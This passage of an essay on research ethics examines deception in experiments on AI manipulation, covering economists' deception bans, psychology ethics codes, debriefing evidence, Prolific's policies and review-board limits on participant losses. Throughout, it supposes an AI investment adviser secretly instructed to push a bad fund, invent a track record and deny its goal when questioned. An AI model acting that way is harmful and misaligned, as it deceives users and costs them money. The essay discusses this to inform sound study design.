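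The researchers paid each person for one randomly chosen round, and the final round usually paid least. Among people paid for that round, 40% of those who had been deceived returned, compared with 62% of those who had not. Among everyone else, the deception made almost no difference. Perhaps the unlucky participants suspected that the researchers had cheated them of money as well. This difference was not statistically significant after the correction either, but it is a warning for manipulation studies, where the people who learn that they were misled may also be the ones who earned least.

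Jamison and colleagues presented their results to economists and psychologists, and each group thought the data supported what it already believed.

Later studies have mostly favoured the psychologists. Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, ran one experiment on people who had experienced deception and another on people who had only learned about it indirectly. Deception did not significantly affect the validity of the results in either experiment. According to Rahwan and colleagues, only 8% of participants dropped out between the two phases of the replication, so selective return is much less likely to have hidden a difference. Charness and colleagues add that the deceived participants came to expect more deception but did not behave differently.

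In *The importance of being honest?*, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) studied the question without deceiving anyone. They recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools, had them play several games about dividing money, and asked about their suspicions and their past experience of deception. People who remembered being deceived were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played much like trusting ones. The Psychonomic Society's summary reports odds of over 30 to 1 in favour of suspicion having no effect. However, the study could include only people who still volunteered for research, so it missed anyone whom deception had driven away.

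Rahwan and colleagues randomly varied what they told online workers about a study's purpose. In two experiments, with 927 and 1,209 participants, people reported their own coin flips or die rolls and could lie to earn more, up to 50 cents. Giving a false purpose had no reliable effect on their honesty, even when the researchers tried to arouse suspicion by claiming to study "Juggling Clowns".

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Ortmann and Hertwig's review of older psychology research. They found 14 studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants in conformity experiments, which measure whether people go along with others' judgements. In ten, suspicious people conformed less, and the effects were medium to large in the nine that reported enough data to calculate them. The other four found no significant difference. The review also found that people who had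 experienced deception expected more of it and sometimes behaved differently in later experiments. It found little evidence that merely hearing about deception had such an effect.

These findings can be reconciled, because suspicion should matter most when it concerns what the study measures. Someone who thinks the other people in the room are actors has good reason to ignore their opinions, but doubting a study's stated purpose gives no particular reason to misreport a die roll. An AI manipulation study measures whether people go along with advice, so the conformity studies are probably a better guide to it than the dictator games or the dice studies. The conformity studies are not conclusive, because people who resist pressure may also be more suspicious by temperament, or may claim afterwards to have seen through the trick.

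A larger gap in the evidence concerns lies about pay, which most directly threaten a payment-based experiment. Jamison and colleagues lied about who the partner was, and Rahwan and colleagues lied about the purpose of the study, but neither team lied about how it would calculate participants' pay. It would be rash to assume that people who tolerate a fake partner will also tolerate a fake bonus.

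### What researchers and participants object to

The ban also depends on how much participants know and care about it. Charness and colleagues asked experimental economists and students from three laboratories' participant pools to rate seven practices on a scale from 1 to 7. They chose practices whose status is disputed and left out clear-cut lies. The table gives the average ratings. The last column shows how appropriate economists considered each practice if the research question was important and there was no other good way to answer it.

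| Practice | Deceptive: economists | Deceptive: students | Appropriate: economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using undisclosed confederates or bots | 5.33 | 4.20 | 3.88 |
| Relying on people to misread the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| Adding surprise rounds | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.75 |
| Reporting an unrepresentative average of others' choices | 3.76 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Not telling people they are in an experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 | 5.25 |
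| Rematching people only within a hidden subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Using people's answers in undisclosed ways | 3.18 | 3.72 | 5.19 |

Economists objected most to undisclosed confederates (people secretly working for the researcher) and bots. Students were most bothered by not knowing they were in an experiment, which in this scenario also meant working without pay. In general, students rated deception less unethical than economists did, at 2.75 compared with 4.68. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because economists could have read their version of the question as asking about deception that continued after the debriefing. A quarter of students said they would take part less often in experiments at a laboratory that had deceived them.

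Only 27% of students knew that their laboratory banned deception, and only 21% thought it never deceived anyone. This weakens the case for the ban as it now operates, because a policy can't build trust among participants who haven't heard of it. They might still trust a laboratory because it has never lied to them. Charness and colleagues recommend telling participants about the ban.

They also see room for exceptions, and cite four conditions that Cooper proposed in 2014. Deception must do participants no more harm than an ordinary economics experiment does, and the study must be prohibitively difficult without it. Researchers must debrief participants adequately, and the study must be valuable enough to justify the downsides.

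The imaginary investment adviser study might satisfy the first condition if participants could lose only their endowment, since people in honest economics experiments often earn less by choosing badly. It would be much harder to defend if they could lose their own savings. The second condition is a problem for any AI study that could have used a truthful design. The fourth brings back the moral hazard unless someone other than the researcher judges the study's value.

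### Covert goals and unused bonus rules

Under Krawczyk's definition, which Hersch quotes, researchers deceive by omission if they deliberately leave out relevant information that participants may want, without making them aware that something is missing. The information must also be likely to change some people's behaviour or make them significantly less willing to take part. An undisclosed instruction to promote the bad fund would probably meet this definition. The quiz experiment probably would not, because its warning that a chat partner might not be helpful made participants aware that there was something they didn't know.

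Economists do let researchers withhold a good deal of information about algorithms. Alekseev and Strobel (2026) state in *A taxonomy of AI experiments* that AI experiments in economics and finance do not use deception, unlike some in computer science and psychology. But one of their examples is an experimental market whose participants knew only that they might be trading with a computer. The researchers did not tell them whether they were, what strategy the computer followed or who received its earnings.

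This precedent only partly covers an AI adviser. People expect other traders to pursue their own profit, so a trading algorithm with an undisclosed strategy doesn't violate their expectations. But many people will assume that an adviser is trying to help, and a study that gives the adviser a covert goal relies on that mistake. Such a study resembles the second practice in the table, which economists rated as nearly as deceptive as hidden bots and slightly less appropriate.

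The adviser's own false statements may also count as deception by the researchers. Some economists avoid lying by paying one participant to deceive another, which Hersch compares to subcontracting. The paid participant can still choose to be honest, but an AI that invents a track record because researchers told it to is closer to a confederate following a script. Still, participants only need to believe the researchers' instructions, and they could learn that an adviser had lied without concluding that the instructions were false, as long as the researchers had never vouched for the adviser.

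A bonus rule that researchers never apply is a much simpler case, because it is a lie about payment. Like the invented market test, *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* (2021) used such a rule. Participants believed that their pay depended on their accuracy, but the researchers gave everyone €15. They explained that they were following their institute's guidelines on fair reimbursement, which therefore contributed to a false statement about money. The researchers acknowledged that standards on deception differ between disciplines.

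All of those participants said afterwards that they had believed the payment rule, so the deception may have done little damage within the study. The public-good argument concerns the next study, which may include people who now know that a promised bonus can be fictitious. Paying everyone generously doesn't remove that knowledge. Charness and colleagues mention surveys of students and applied economists in which most respondents wanted to ban researchers from withholding promised payments, but paying everyone equally is a slightly different offence, since some participants receive more than the rule would have given them.

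Economists have not agreed on what to do about online research. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (2026) still describes deception as "essentially seen as malpractice" in economics. Gneezy would keep the strict rule in physical laboratories, where participants can learn to trust it, and adopt a looser one online that prohibits lies but allows some misleading omissions. He also mentions a possible online platform with a strict rule that every participant knows about. Under his looser rule, researchers running an online study could probably leave out an AI adviser's goal, but they would have to run the market test they had promised.

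## When does psychology allow deception, and what can debriefing undo?

Psychologists share the economists' worry about trust, but they have never banned deception, because much of what they study changes once participants know what the researchers are looking for. Their ethics codes allow researchers to lie under certain conditions, mainly that participants are told the truth afterwards. If an AI has talked a participant out of money, telling them the truth afterwards may not undo all of the damage.

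### Why psychologists deceive

Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, describe two common justifications for deceiving participants. Some situations are too rare to wait for, so researchers who want to know whether bystanders help a stranger having a seizure usually have to stage one. People also behave differently when they know which behaviour a researcher is watching. Participants who knew a study was about giving in to social pressure would probably give in less.

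Covert influence looks like a clear example of the second problem. If researchers reveal that the investment adviser is meant to promote one of the funds, participants may resist its advice partly to avoid looking gullible. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a warning and product labels made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose the promoted books. But the researchers could learn this only by also testing the chatbot on people who had no warning.

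Researchers can also use deception to avoid causing real harm. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, participants believed they were giving another person painful electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. Even *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, which is highly critical of deception, acknowledges the argument that pretending to harm someone is better than actually harming them. By the same reasoning, telling participants that they have lost $10 and then paying them in full is kinder than keeping the $10.

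Deception remains common in psychology. Hertwig and Ortmann report that the share of articles using deception in a leading social psychology journal peaked at 73% in 1978 and had fallen to about 30% by 1989. In another journal, more than half of the 117 studies published in 2002 used it. Deception became more common in marketing and consumer research, which is closer to experiments on AI sales talk. *Deception in psychological research* (Kimmel, 2011) reports that the share of such studies using deception rose from 43% to 80% between 1975 and 2007 among those it examined, although most of the deceptions were mild.

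### The conditions in the ethics codes

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code allows deception only if:

- the study's significant scientific, educational or applied value justifies it;
- no effective alternative without deception is feasible;
- researchers don't expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress;
- they explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when a participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends;
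- they let participants withdraw their data.

Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing more generally, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If psychologists learn that the study has harmed someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

The British Psychological Society's code of human research ethics has similar conditions and gives particular weight to how participants react when they learn the truth. Deception is inappropriate if they are likely to be angry or to object. This test could be hard for a manipulation study to pass, since people who have just lost money to an AI have an obvious reason to object.

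The APA's deception standard doesn't mention money. Losing $10 of an endowment would cause few people severe distress, so the standard would not automatically rule out the imaginary investment adviser. But Standard 8.02 requires psychologists to tell people beforehand about foreseeable risks that could affect their willingness to take part. Researchers who hid the adviser's goal would still have to disclose that participants could lose money.

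The rule that researchers may deceive people only when there is no alternative is hard to enforce. Kimmel thinks deception should be a last resort, but he finds no indication of how often researchers look for alternatives first, or that ethics boards make them document the search. He suggests trying a procedure on a few people, asking them what they think is happening, and removing the deception step by step as long as they don't guess what is really going on. Researchers testing the investment adviser could begin by calling it impartial, then drop that claim, and then warn people that it may not be helpful. If people still didn't guess the adviser's goal, the researchers wouldn't need to call it impartial.

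The APA is revising its code. A December 2024 draft of the *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* would permit deception when researchers cannot achieve a study's value by other methods, and would no longer require that value to be "significant". Taken literally, this could permit deception in a fairly trivial study, provided no other method would work. The draft would also replace the duty to minimise harm with a duty to "address and report the harm, as appropriate". These changes may not survive, since the APA conference programme *Ethics Committee Presents* still listed a discussion of the current draft for August 2026.

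### Critics within psychology

Some of the earliest objections to deception came from psychologists. Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, accepted that many experiments had good reasons for it. But he feared that participants would become increasingly distrustful, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes". He also disliked the spirit in which colleagues competed to devise clever deceptions. Kimmel mentions a 1968 experiment that used 18 deceptions.

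In her 1985 article *Research Using Intentional Deception*, Diana Baumrind, who had criticised Milgram's experiments in 1964, argued that researchers who lie to get consent violate participants' right to decide for themselves, and that useful findings don't entitle researchers to do so. But she did not object to all secrecy. Hertwig and Ortmann quote her view that "absence of full disclosure does not constitute intentional deception". By that standard, calling the investment adviser impartial would be wrong, but saying nothing about its goal might be acceptable.

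Defenders of deception reply that participants mostly don't mind it. Larry Christensen concluded from a 1988 review that participants didn't feel harmed and didn't seem to object to being misled. Kimmel adds that participants in some studies enjoyed deceptive experiments more than honest ones and thought they learned more from them. He compares most present-day deceptions to white lies, and points out that a tedious honest study also imposes on people.

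These findings partly address Kelman's concerns, although the evidence on suspicion that economists cite is mixed. They do not address Baumrind's, because a person who is untroubled afterwards still had no chance to refuse. Hertwig and Ortmann noted that Christensen's review omitted his own study from about a decade earlier, in which he concluded that people who knowingly took part in a manipulative experiment would try to resist manipulation in later ones. In research on AI manipulation, a participant who bears no grudge but has learned to resist could still distort the results.

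### What a debriefing can repair

Debriefing gives participants information, so it is best at correcting the effects of false information. Suppose a participant has lost $6 of her endowment to the investment adviser. If she still believes that the bad fund has an excellent record, the researchers can tell her that the adviser made it up. If she worries that she chose badly, they can explain that the adviser set out to mislead her, which may comfort her but may also embarrass her. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, cite evidence that learning about a deception distresses at least some participants.

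The explanation doesn't return her $6. Researchers would have to reimburse her or, as in the e-book experiment, let her revise her choice before it took effect. They also can't return the half-hour she might not have given them if she had known what the study involved. She can withdraw her data so they can't use her answers, but she has still taken part.

Debriefing can itself damage trust, because it is usually how participants find out that researchers lied to them. An honest debriefing may earn back some of that trust, but many participants would never have lost it without a debriefing. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing to compensation for negligence, which can make up for damage without cancelling the violation of a person's rights.

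### Beliefs that survive correction

Even false beliefs can be hard to correct through debriefing. In the classic demonstration, *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people who had received good scores rated their own ability higher than people who had received bad ones. One explanation is that participants had thought of reasons for their scores, and those reasons still seemed sound after the scores were discredited. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

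Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested the kind of debriefing that most university ethics boards require. They showed some participants misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and measured vaccine hesitancy either before or after the debriefing. Hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher before the debriefing than among people who had read unrelated material, and still 8.4 points higher after it. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have helped somewhat or not at all, but it clearly did not undo the full effect of the misinformation. Standard debriefings worked better for non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

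Clayton and colleagues then tried a more demanding version. Participants read a detailed correction immediately after the researchers measured the misinformation's effect, and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments with a total of 4,772 people, this debriefing made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect. But some participants may only have repeated what they had just affirmed. The researchers recommend following people for longer to see whether the correction lasts.

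*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) followed people up, but only for a week. Readers of an Irish news website saw invented stories about COVID-19, then saw each story again with an explanation of why it was false. A week later, they rated those stories as slightly less truthful than invented stories they had not seen before (18.9 compared with 22.1 on a 100-point scale). The earlier stories no longer had a detectable effect on people's health plans, except that those who had read that coffee protects against severe COVID-19 were slightly less inclined to drink more of it.

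The stories did have some lasting effect. People were more likely to report a false memory of an event if they had read about it the week before. One invented story linked the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy known for misusing Facebook data. At the end of the follow-up, after a further debriefing, 11.5% of people still said they both remembered and believed it. Some may have found it plausible for reasons unrelated to the study. The researchers had no undebriefed comparison group because they were unwilling to leave misinformation uncorrected during a pandemic. Only just over a third of the original participants were in the final sample.

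Studies of false memories about people's own lives are also fairly encouraging. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored videos to persuade 20 people that they had done things they hadn't. Debriefing seemed to undo the effect on belief, but its effect on memory was less clear. *Unringing the bell* reports that very few people still held an implanted false memory or belief three days after debriefing. However, 22 of its 123 participants didn't answer the follow-up survey, and they may have included the people who felt most aggrieved.

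On this evidence, a specific correction that participants have to engage with works much better than a general statement at the end. The Google DeepMind study's debriefing included a compulsory quiz, so it was closer to the first. Greene and Murphy cite a review that found fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a specific debriefing.

AI conversations make specific corrections harder to write. Researchers who invent four news stories can prepare four rebuttals, but an AI adviser may tell each participant something different. A general statement that the adviser promoted the bad fund would not correct its individual claims, including claims about investing that a participant might later apply to her savings. To correct those, researchers would have to check each transcript for falsehoods, or have another AI do it, before the participant left. Participants may also come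 up with their own arguments for the bad fund. If the usual explanation of the 1975 experiment is right, they could keep believing those arguments even after a thorough correction.

### Participants who never reach the end

A debriefing on the last page of an online study reaches only the participants who get that far. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* examined how researchers deal with people who close the browser window early. It started from 770 studies of prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money. Of the 157 that took place online, 42 were published in journals and gave participants false information.

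| Safeguard | Studies reporting it, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Any debriefing | 14 |
| Debriefing for people who dropped out | 0 |
| A way to withdraw data after learning of the deception | 0 |

Papers can omit safeguards that researchers did use, so the reviewers wrote to the researchers. Replies came from 56%, and all confirmed that people who dropped out had received no debriefing. Some had told participants at the start that they could withdraw their data, but participants did not yet know about the deception. The reviewers regard such studies as violations of psychologists' ethical standards. The sample covers one field of research, and the two-thirds of studies that reported no debriefing may include some that debriefed participants without reporting it.

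People who leave a manipulation study early may be those the AI has annoyed, alarmed or already convinced. The reviewers doubt that a "leave the study" button would help much, because people can ignore it. They prefer collecting email addresses at the start and storing them separately from the answers, so that researchers can write to everyone. Recruitment platforms may forbid this, but researchers can usually contact participants through the platform instead. The reviewers' first recommendation is to avoid deception altogether.

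### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Debriefing comes too late to give people a choice about being deceived. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in medical and behavioral research*, proposed that researchers tell people before they enrol that a study involves deception, without revealing what it is. He called this "second order consent", and Miller and colleagues, who include Wendler, call it "authorised deception". Their model consent form states that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has found the form's account of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that participants will hear the truth at the end.

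Telling participants beforehand that a study involves deception meets part of Baumrind's objection, because people who dislike being deceived can decline. If many declined, the study might become impractical, but Miller and colleagues reply that so many refusals would cast doubt on whether it is legitimate to deceive people without telling them.

In practice, a warning may change how participants behave. *Deceiving subjects* reports that when the University of Utah considered adding one to its consent forms, researchers there objected that it could bias the results. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the concern that participants would try to guess which part of the study was untrue.

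Miller and colleagues found only two experiments that tested whether warning participants about possible deception changes their responses, and neither detected an effect. In one, psychology students expected painful electric shocks that never came. Those who had read that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the others, and their pulse and breathing were no different. In the other, 68 students judged responsibility in a rape case after hearing a true or false account of the jury's verdict. Half had read in their consent form that "you may be purposefully misinformed", and their judgements were no different.

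Both experiments are weak evidence for a study of AI advice. Miller and colleagues note that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning, and 68 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. More importantly, neither experiment measured whether people followed advice from someone they had reason to distrust. A person who knows that something in the study is false has good reason to suspect the AI when it starts recommending a fund.

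A narrower warning might protect participants' trust in the payments, which economists care about most. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests naming the area in which deception may occur and promising honesty about everything else. Researchers could tell participants that the study might mislead them about the adviser, but that all statements about payment were true. This would give participants more reason to believe in the stakes, but also to doubt the adviser. A broader warning would reveal less about the adviser but leave participants unsure about the money.

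### Prolific's screening question

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies, asks participants in advance whether they would be comfortable taking part in studies that involve deception. According to Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*, researchers who plan to deceive people must recruit only those who answered yes. Participants can't see which screening questions a study has used, so they don't know whether a particular study will mislead them.

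This avoids putting people on their guard just before they meet the AI, but it is weaker consent than Miller and colleagues propose. Someone who ticked a box months ago may have forgotten it, and had no chance to consider whether they would accept deception in a study about their financial decisions in particular.

Prolific's definition of deception includes withholding information, so hiding the adviser's goal appears to count even if researchers say nothing false about the adviser. As written, its debriefing rules are stricter than common practice because researchers must also debrief people who withdraw or run out of time, for example by revealing the truth on screen right after the deceptive part.

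Prolific also lets researchers promise a bonus that participants will not receive, or falsely claim that they will donate bonuses to charity, if the deception is necessary and they "fully explain and resolve" it in the debriefing. The guidance doesn't specify whether resolving it means paying the promised bonus or only explaining why there isn't one. Under these rules, a study could apparently use an invented investment with a fictitious pay-out, but it could not pretend to collect personal data. Prolific's examples of such pretence include interfaces that resemble real financial systems, so a realistic page for opening a brokerage account would probably break the rule even if it saved no data.

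Prolific discloses this policy to participants in *What are deception studies?*, which warns that a supposed fellow participant may be an AI bot and that potential bonuses "may not be real". This is fairer to participants, but it also gives them a reason to distrust promised payments, which is the economists' concern. Even a researcher who always pays what she promises recruits from people who may have read that others don't.

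Nobody seems to have tested whether people who agree to be deceived are more suspicious than those who refuse. They might be, because the screening question reminds them that researchers sometimes lie. They could just as well be more trusting, and agree because they expect researchers to treat them well. Experienced participants might also be more likely to agree because they found earlier deceptions harmless.

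If researchers randomly assign everyone who said yes to either an AI or a control group, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the size of the effect may not apply to other people. An unusually wary sample would make the AI look less persuasive than it is, and an unusually trusting one would make it look more persuasive. Researchers could check this without deceiving anyone by running a study of AI advice that compares how often people who said yes and people who said no follow bad recommendations.

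## What financial losses will an ethics board approve?

Participants who agree to be deceived can't fully judge what they might lose, so in the United States an institutional review board has to judge it for them. No federal rule on ethics review sets a maximum loss or forbids studies in which participants lose their own money. Each board uses its own judgement to set a limit, and some universities and laboratories have written stricter rules for themselves.

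### Weighing a loss against what it teaches

The principles behind US ethics review come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission listed economic harm among the risks of research, along with psychological, physical, legal and social harm. Under the report, boards should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits to participants and to society, including new knowledge.

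This balance does not rule out financial losses. The commission accepted that benefits to others can sometimes be enough to justify a risk, provided that researchers protect participants' rights. But it gave special weight to participants' own risks and benefits, and wanted researchers to impose only the risks that the research requires. A board reviewing the imaginary investment adviser study could reasonably ask whether researchers would learn as much with a $2 endowment as with a $10 one.

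Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in an experiment indefensible, citing the Belmont Report. The report is less absolute. It mentions the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that researchers should not injure one person however much others might benefit, but adds that learning what is harmful may require exposing people to risk. The disagreement may depend on the difference between risking harm and aiming for it. Researchers testing a drug hope for no side effects, but researchers testing a manipulative adviser need some people to choose badly. Although calling a $2 loss an injury overstates it, needing bad choices brings the study closer to what Bernard opposed.

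*Protection of Human Subjects* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 45, part 46) sets the binding rules. A board must find that researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks of the research, so it shouldn't reject the adviser study merely because fraudsters might learn from the results.

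### How much is a minimal risk?

Several of these rules depend on whether a study involves more than minimal risk. A risk is minimal if the probability and magnitude of harm are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition doesn't mention money, so boards have to decide how large a loss can be and still count as minimal risk. People often waste a few dollars on a bad purchase, so a loss of that size would probably qualify. A $500 loss probably would not, even though many people have had one.

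They also need to decide whose daily life to use as the standard. Florida State University (2022) tells researchers to use the average healthy person living in a safe environment, rather than the people they plan to recruit. By that standard, a $500 loss does not count as minimal risk just because the participants are day traders who often lose as much. But the standard can understate a risk, since losing $20 may be trivial for the average person but serious for someone behind on rent.

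Florida State classifies "temporary or moderate financial costs or loss" as a moderate risk and severe or permanent financial harm as a high one. The full board must review studies with either level of risk. The university gives no dollar amounts, but its example of a moderate loss is wages lost during a short absence from work. Most American workers earn far more in a day than participants stood to lose in the AI studies described earlier.

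### Small hidden losses or large disclosed ones

The lightest form of oversight is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to take part. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting negative effect, and researchers must have no reason to expect participants to find them offensive or embarrassing. According to advisory guidance from HHS (2017), only the intervention has to be brief, so researchers could follow people for weeks after a short conversation with an AI.

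One of the regulation's examples is a study in which people divide "a nominal amount of received cash" between themselves and someone else. An adviser study with a small endowment is fairly similar, because participants can lose only money they have just received. Researchers would find it hard to call the study harmless if participants were investing their own savings.

The exemption covers deception about a study's nature or purposes only if participants agree beforehand to be kept unaware of them or misled about them. This is a form of the authorised deception discussed earlier, and Prolific's general screening question might not be specific enough to count as agreement. The exemption also doesn't mention lies about payment, so it is unclear whether researchers would need the same agreement before using an invented bonus rule.

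Without the exemption, researchers can ask a board to let them leave out some of what participants normally learn before consenting, such as the study's purpose. The board may agree if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out otherwise;
- the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

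The minimal-risk condition matters most for financial losses. A board can approve a fairly large loss if participants know what they are risking and why, but it can let researchers hide their purpose only if the risk is minimal. If an AI with a covert goal might cost participants their savings, the researchers would have to explain the study's purpose beforehand, which could defeat that purpose.

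| Route to approval | Financial risk allowed | Can researchers hide the AI's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for benign interventions | None that makes the study harmful | Only if participants agree beforehand to be unaware or misled |
| Altered consent | Minimal | Yes, if the study meets the other conditions |
| Ordinary consent | No fixed limit, but reasonable for the knowledge gained | Probably not, if the goal is central to the study's purpose |

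A board that alters consent may omit specific items, but participants must still receive the information that a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to take part. That might well include the fact that the adviser will try to talk them into a bad fund. However, the board can avoid this requirement by waiving consent altogether, under the same conditions that apply to altering it.

The Belmont commission also thought that researchers should always answer direct questions about a study truthfully and never conceal risks to get people to cooperate. In an AI study, a suspicious participant is more likely to question the chatbot than the researchers. If she asks whether it is trying to sell her something, a chatbot instructed to hide its goal may deny it. The commission was writing in 1979 and had no reason to consider whether researchers are responsible for the chatbot's answer.

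Ethics boards do approve studies that mislead people about AI when little is at stake. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told two-thirds of their 162 participants that they were using a better or worse model than they were. The researchers' institutional ethics board approved the procedures. The only money that depended on performance was a $10 bonus for the best entry in each of three tasks, and the false descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work. Approving a chatbot that tries to lower people's earnings would go considerably further.

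### What universities and laboratories add

University guidance usually treats financial loss as an incidental cost of taking part. The University of Oregon's *Risks to Participants* defines economic risk in terms of lost wages, damage to employability and payments for procedures. Loyola University Chicago asks researchers whether participants will have expenses, such as travel, and how the researchers will compensate them. Neither university sets a maximum loss, and neither's guidance seems to be written for studies designed to make people lose money.

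Some universities have rules that would make it hard to let participants stake their own money. Colorado College's *Guidance for Incentive Payments for Research or Survey Participants* tells researchers never to require people to spend their own money to get an incentive, such as a discount coupon that is worth something only to a person who buys the product. The University of Oregon's *Guidance on Compensation* forbids requiring participants to buy a ticket, or contribute anything else of economic value, to enter a prize drawing. It also notes that "lottery" and "raffle" have specific meanings in state law. Gambling law could be a separate obstacle to a study in which people pay for a chance to win.

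Laboratories can set more precise rules. ESSEXLab's *Overview and Lab Policy* (2023), which covers a behavioural science laboratory at the University of Essex in England, requires that every participant leave with at least £5, the fee for turning up. Participants must also earn an average of at least £10 an hour on top of that, and each experimental group must meet this minimum separately.

Suppose researchers at Essex ran the adviser study as a half-hour session, with the £5 fee and a £10 endowment. Manipulated participants keep 40% of their endowment on average, so they would leave with an average of £9, £1 below the required average. A £12.50 endowment would raise their average to £10, while the control group, who keep 90%, would leave with £16.25. The policy would therefore allow an AI to cost people money if the researchers paid enough that even the manipulated group earned the normal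 rate on average.

ESSEXLab bans deception even when an ethics board has approved it. Researchers who invite participants to donate part of their pay must make the donation by the end of the study and keep the receipts. The Google DeepMind policy task could not have run there because its non-profits were invented.

CESARE's *Codice etico* (2025), the ethics code of an experimental economics laboratory at Luiss University in Rome, forbids researchers to manipulate anyone's payment "downwards in a fraudulent or deceptive manner". The rule is probably aimed at rigged dice and broken promises. But researchers who instruct an adviser to lie about a fund also use deception to reduce what people earn, so they might need special permission, which the code allows them to seek.

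The Economic Science Association's *ESA Ethical Guidelines* (2022) apply to experimental economists more widely. They state that payments should not induce people to take risky or harmful actions, and that researchers should seek approval from an ethics board or similar body for controversial payment practices. Taken literally, the rule against inducing risky actions would exclude many ordinary economics experiments in which people choose between lotteries, so it presumably refers to more serious risks. Like Prolific, the association also counts intentionally withholding key information as deception.

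### Can someone consent to a bad bet?

Adults buy lottery tickets, trade shares and play poker without an ethics board's approval. A study could be safer than any of these, because researchers can cap the loss and tell participants the cap beforehand. The Belmont commission thought it disrespectful to deny people the freedom to act on their considered judgements. A board that won't let an informed adult risk $20 of her own money in a study might seem to deny her that freedom.

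But agreeing to a lottery is different from agreeing to let someone manipulate you into a bad bet. In the imaginary study, a consent form could truthfully warn everyone that they might lose up to $10. The control group would then lose $1 on average and the manipulated group $6. The warning would cover only how large the loss could be, while the adviser changes how likely it is. A gambler also relies on her own judgement to decide when to stop, and manipulation impairs that judgement.

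Poker is a harder case because players willingly risk money against people who try to deceive them, though they know who those people are. Researchers could offer participants something similar by warning them that the adviser may mislead them and telling them how much people lost on average in a pilot study. Someone who still wanted to take part would have given fairly good consent, but the warning would also have put her on her guard.

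How easily people can refuse also matters. Someone who depends on income from online studies may accept one she dislikes, or stay in a conversation that has become unpleasant, because she needs the money. US rules require researchers to tell participants that they can leave without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to, but it isn't obvious what someone is entitled to halfway through an investment task. A participant who left early would usually receive only the show-up fee at CESARE, while ESSEXLab would also pay for the time she had spent.

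Online workers can still consent. Many can choose among several studies, and blocking the endowment version of the adviser study would cost even the average manipulated participant $8. The objection is much stronger when people risk their own money, because those who most need the fee can least afford the loss.

### Paying too much

Researchers who can't let people risk their own money could give them a large endowment instead, but boards also worry about overpaying. The Belmont commission warned against "undue influence", by which it meant using an excessive or improper reward to get people to take part. It added that a normally acceptable payment could be undue influence if the person was especially vulnerable. An endowment of $500 would make the adviser study more realistic, but it might also tempt people to ignore the study's risks.

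*Pill or bill* reports an online experiment that casts some doubt on this worry. The 483 participants judged hypothetical clinical trials and expected more side effects when a trial paid more, so high pay may act partly as a warning. Most were also more willing to approve a trial on ethical grounds if it paid well. But judging a hypothetical trial is different from turning down money you need. A large endowment might also make people suspect a risk without knowing that the risk comes from the adviser.

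Colorado College describes $5 to $10 as the standard incentive for participants and caps incentives at $100 per person. If the cap includes money given to participants to stake, and they can't stake their own, nobody in a study there could lose more than $100.

Equal stakes also put a larger share of a poorer participant's income at risk, which may make her more careful than a richer one, or more desperate. Differences in how much people lose would therefore not simply reflect how easy they are to manipulate. Researchers could set higher stakes for richer participants, but they would then be paying them more for the same work.

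### Protecting the likeliest victims

The Belmont commission warned researchers against choosing people for "their manipulability, rather than for reasons directly related to the problem being studied". This warning is harder to apply when the problem being studied is manipulation, because how easily someone can be manipulated is then directly relevant. Leaving out the most susceptible people would make an AI look less dangerous than it is.

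The federal rules allow researchers to enroll poor people but require additional safeguards when they are likely to take part. The rules list "economically or educationally disadvantaged persons" among those who may be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to turn to less burdened groups first, unless a study directly concerned the more burdened group's condition. A study of how chatbots exploit people in debt might meet that exception, but a general study of investment advice probably would not.

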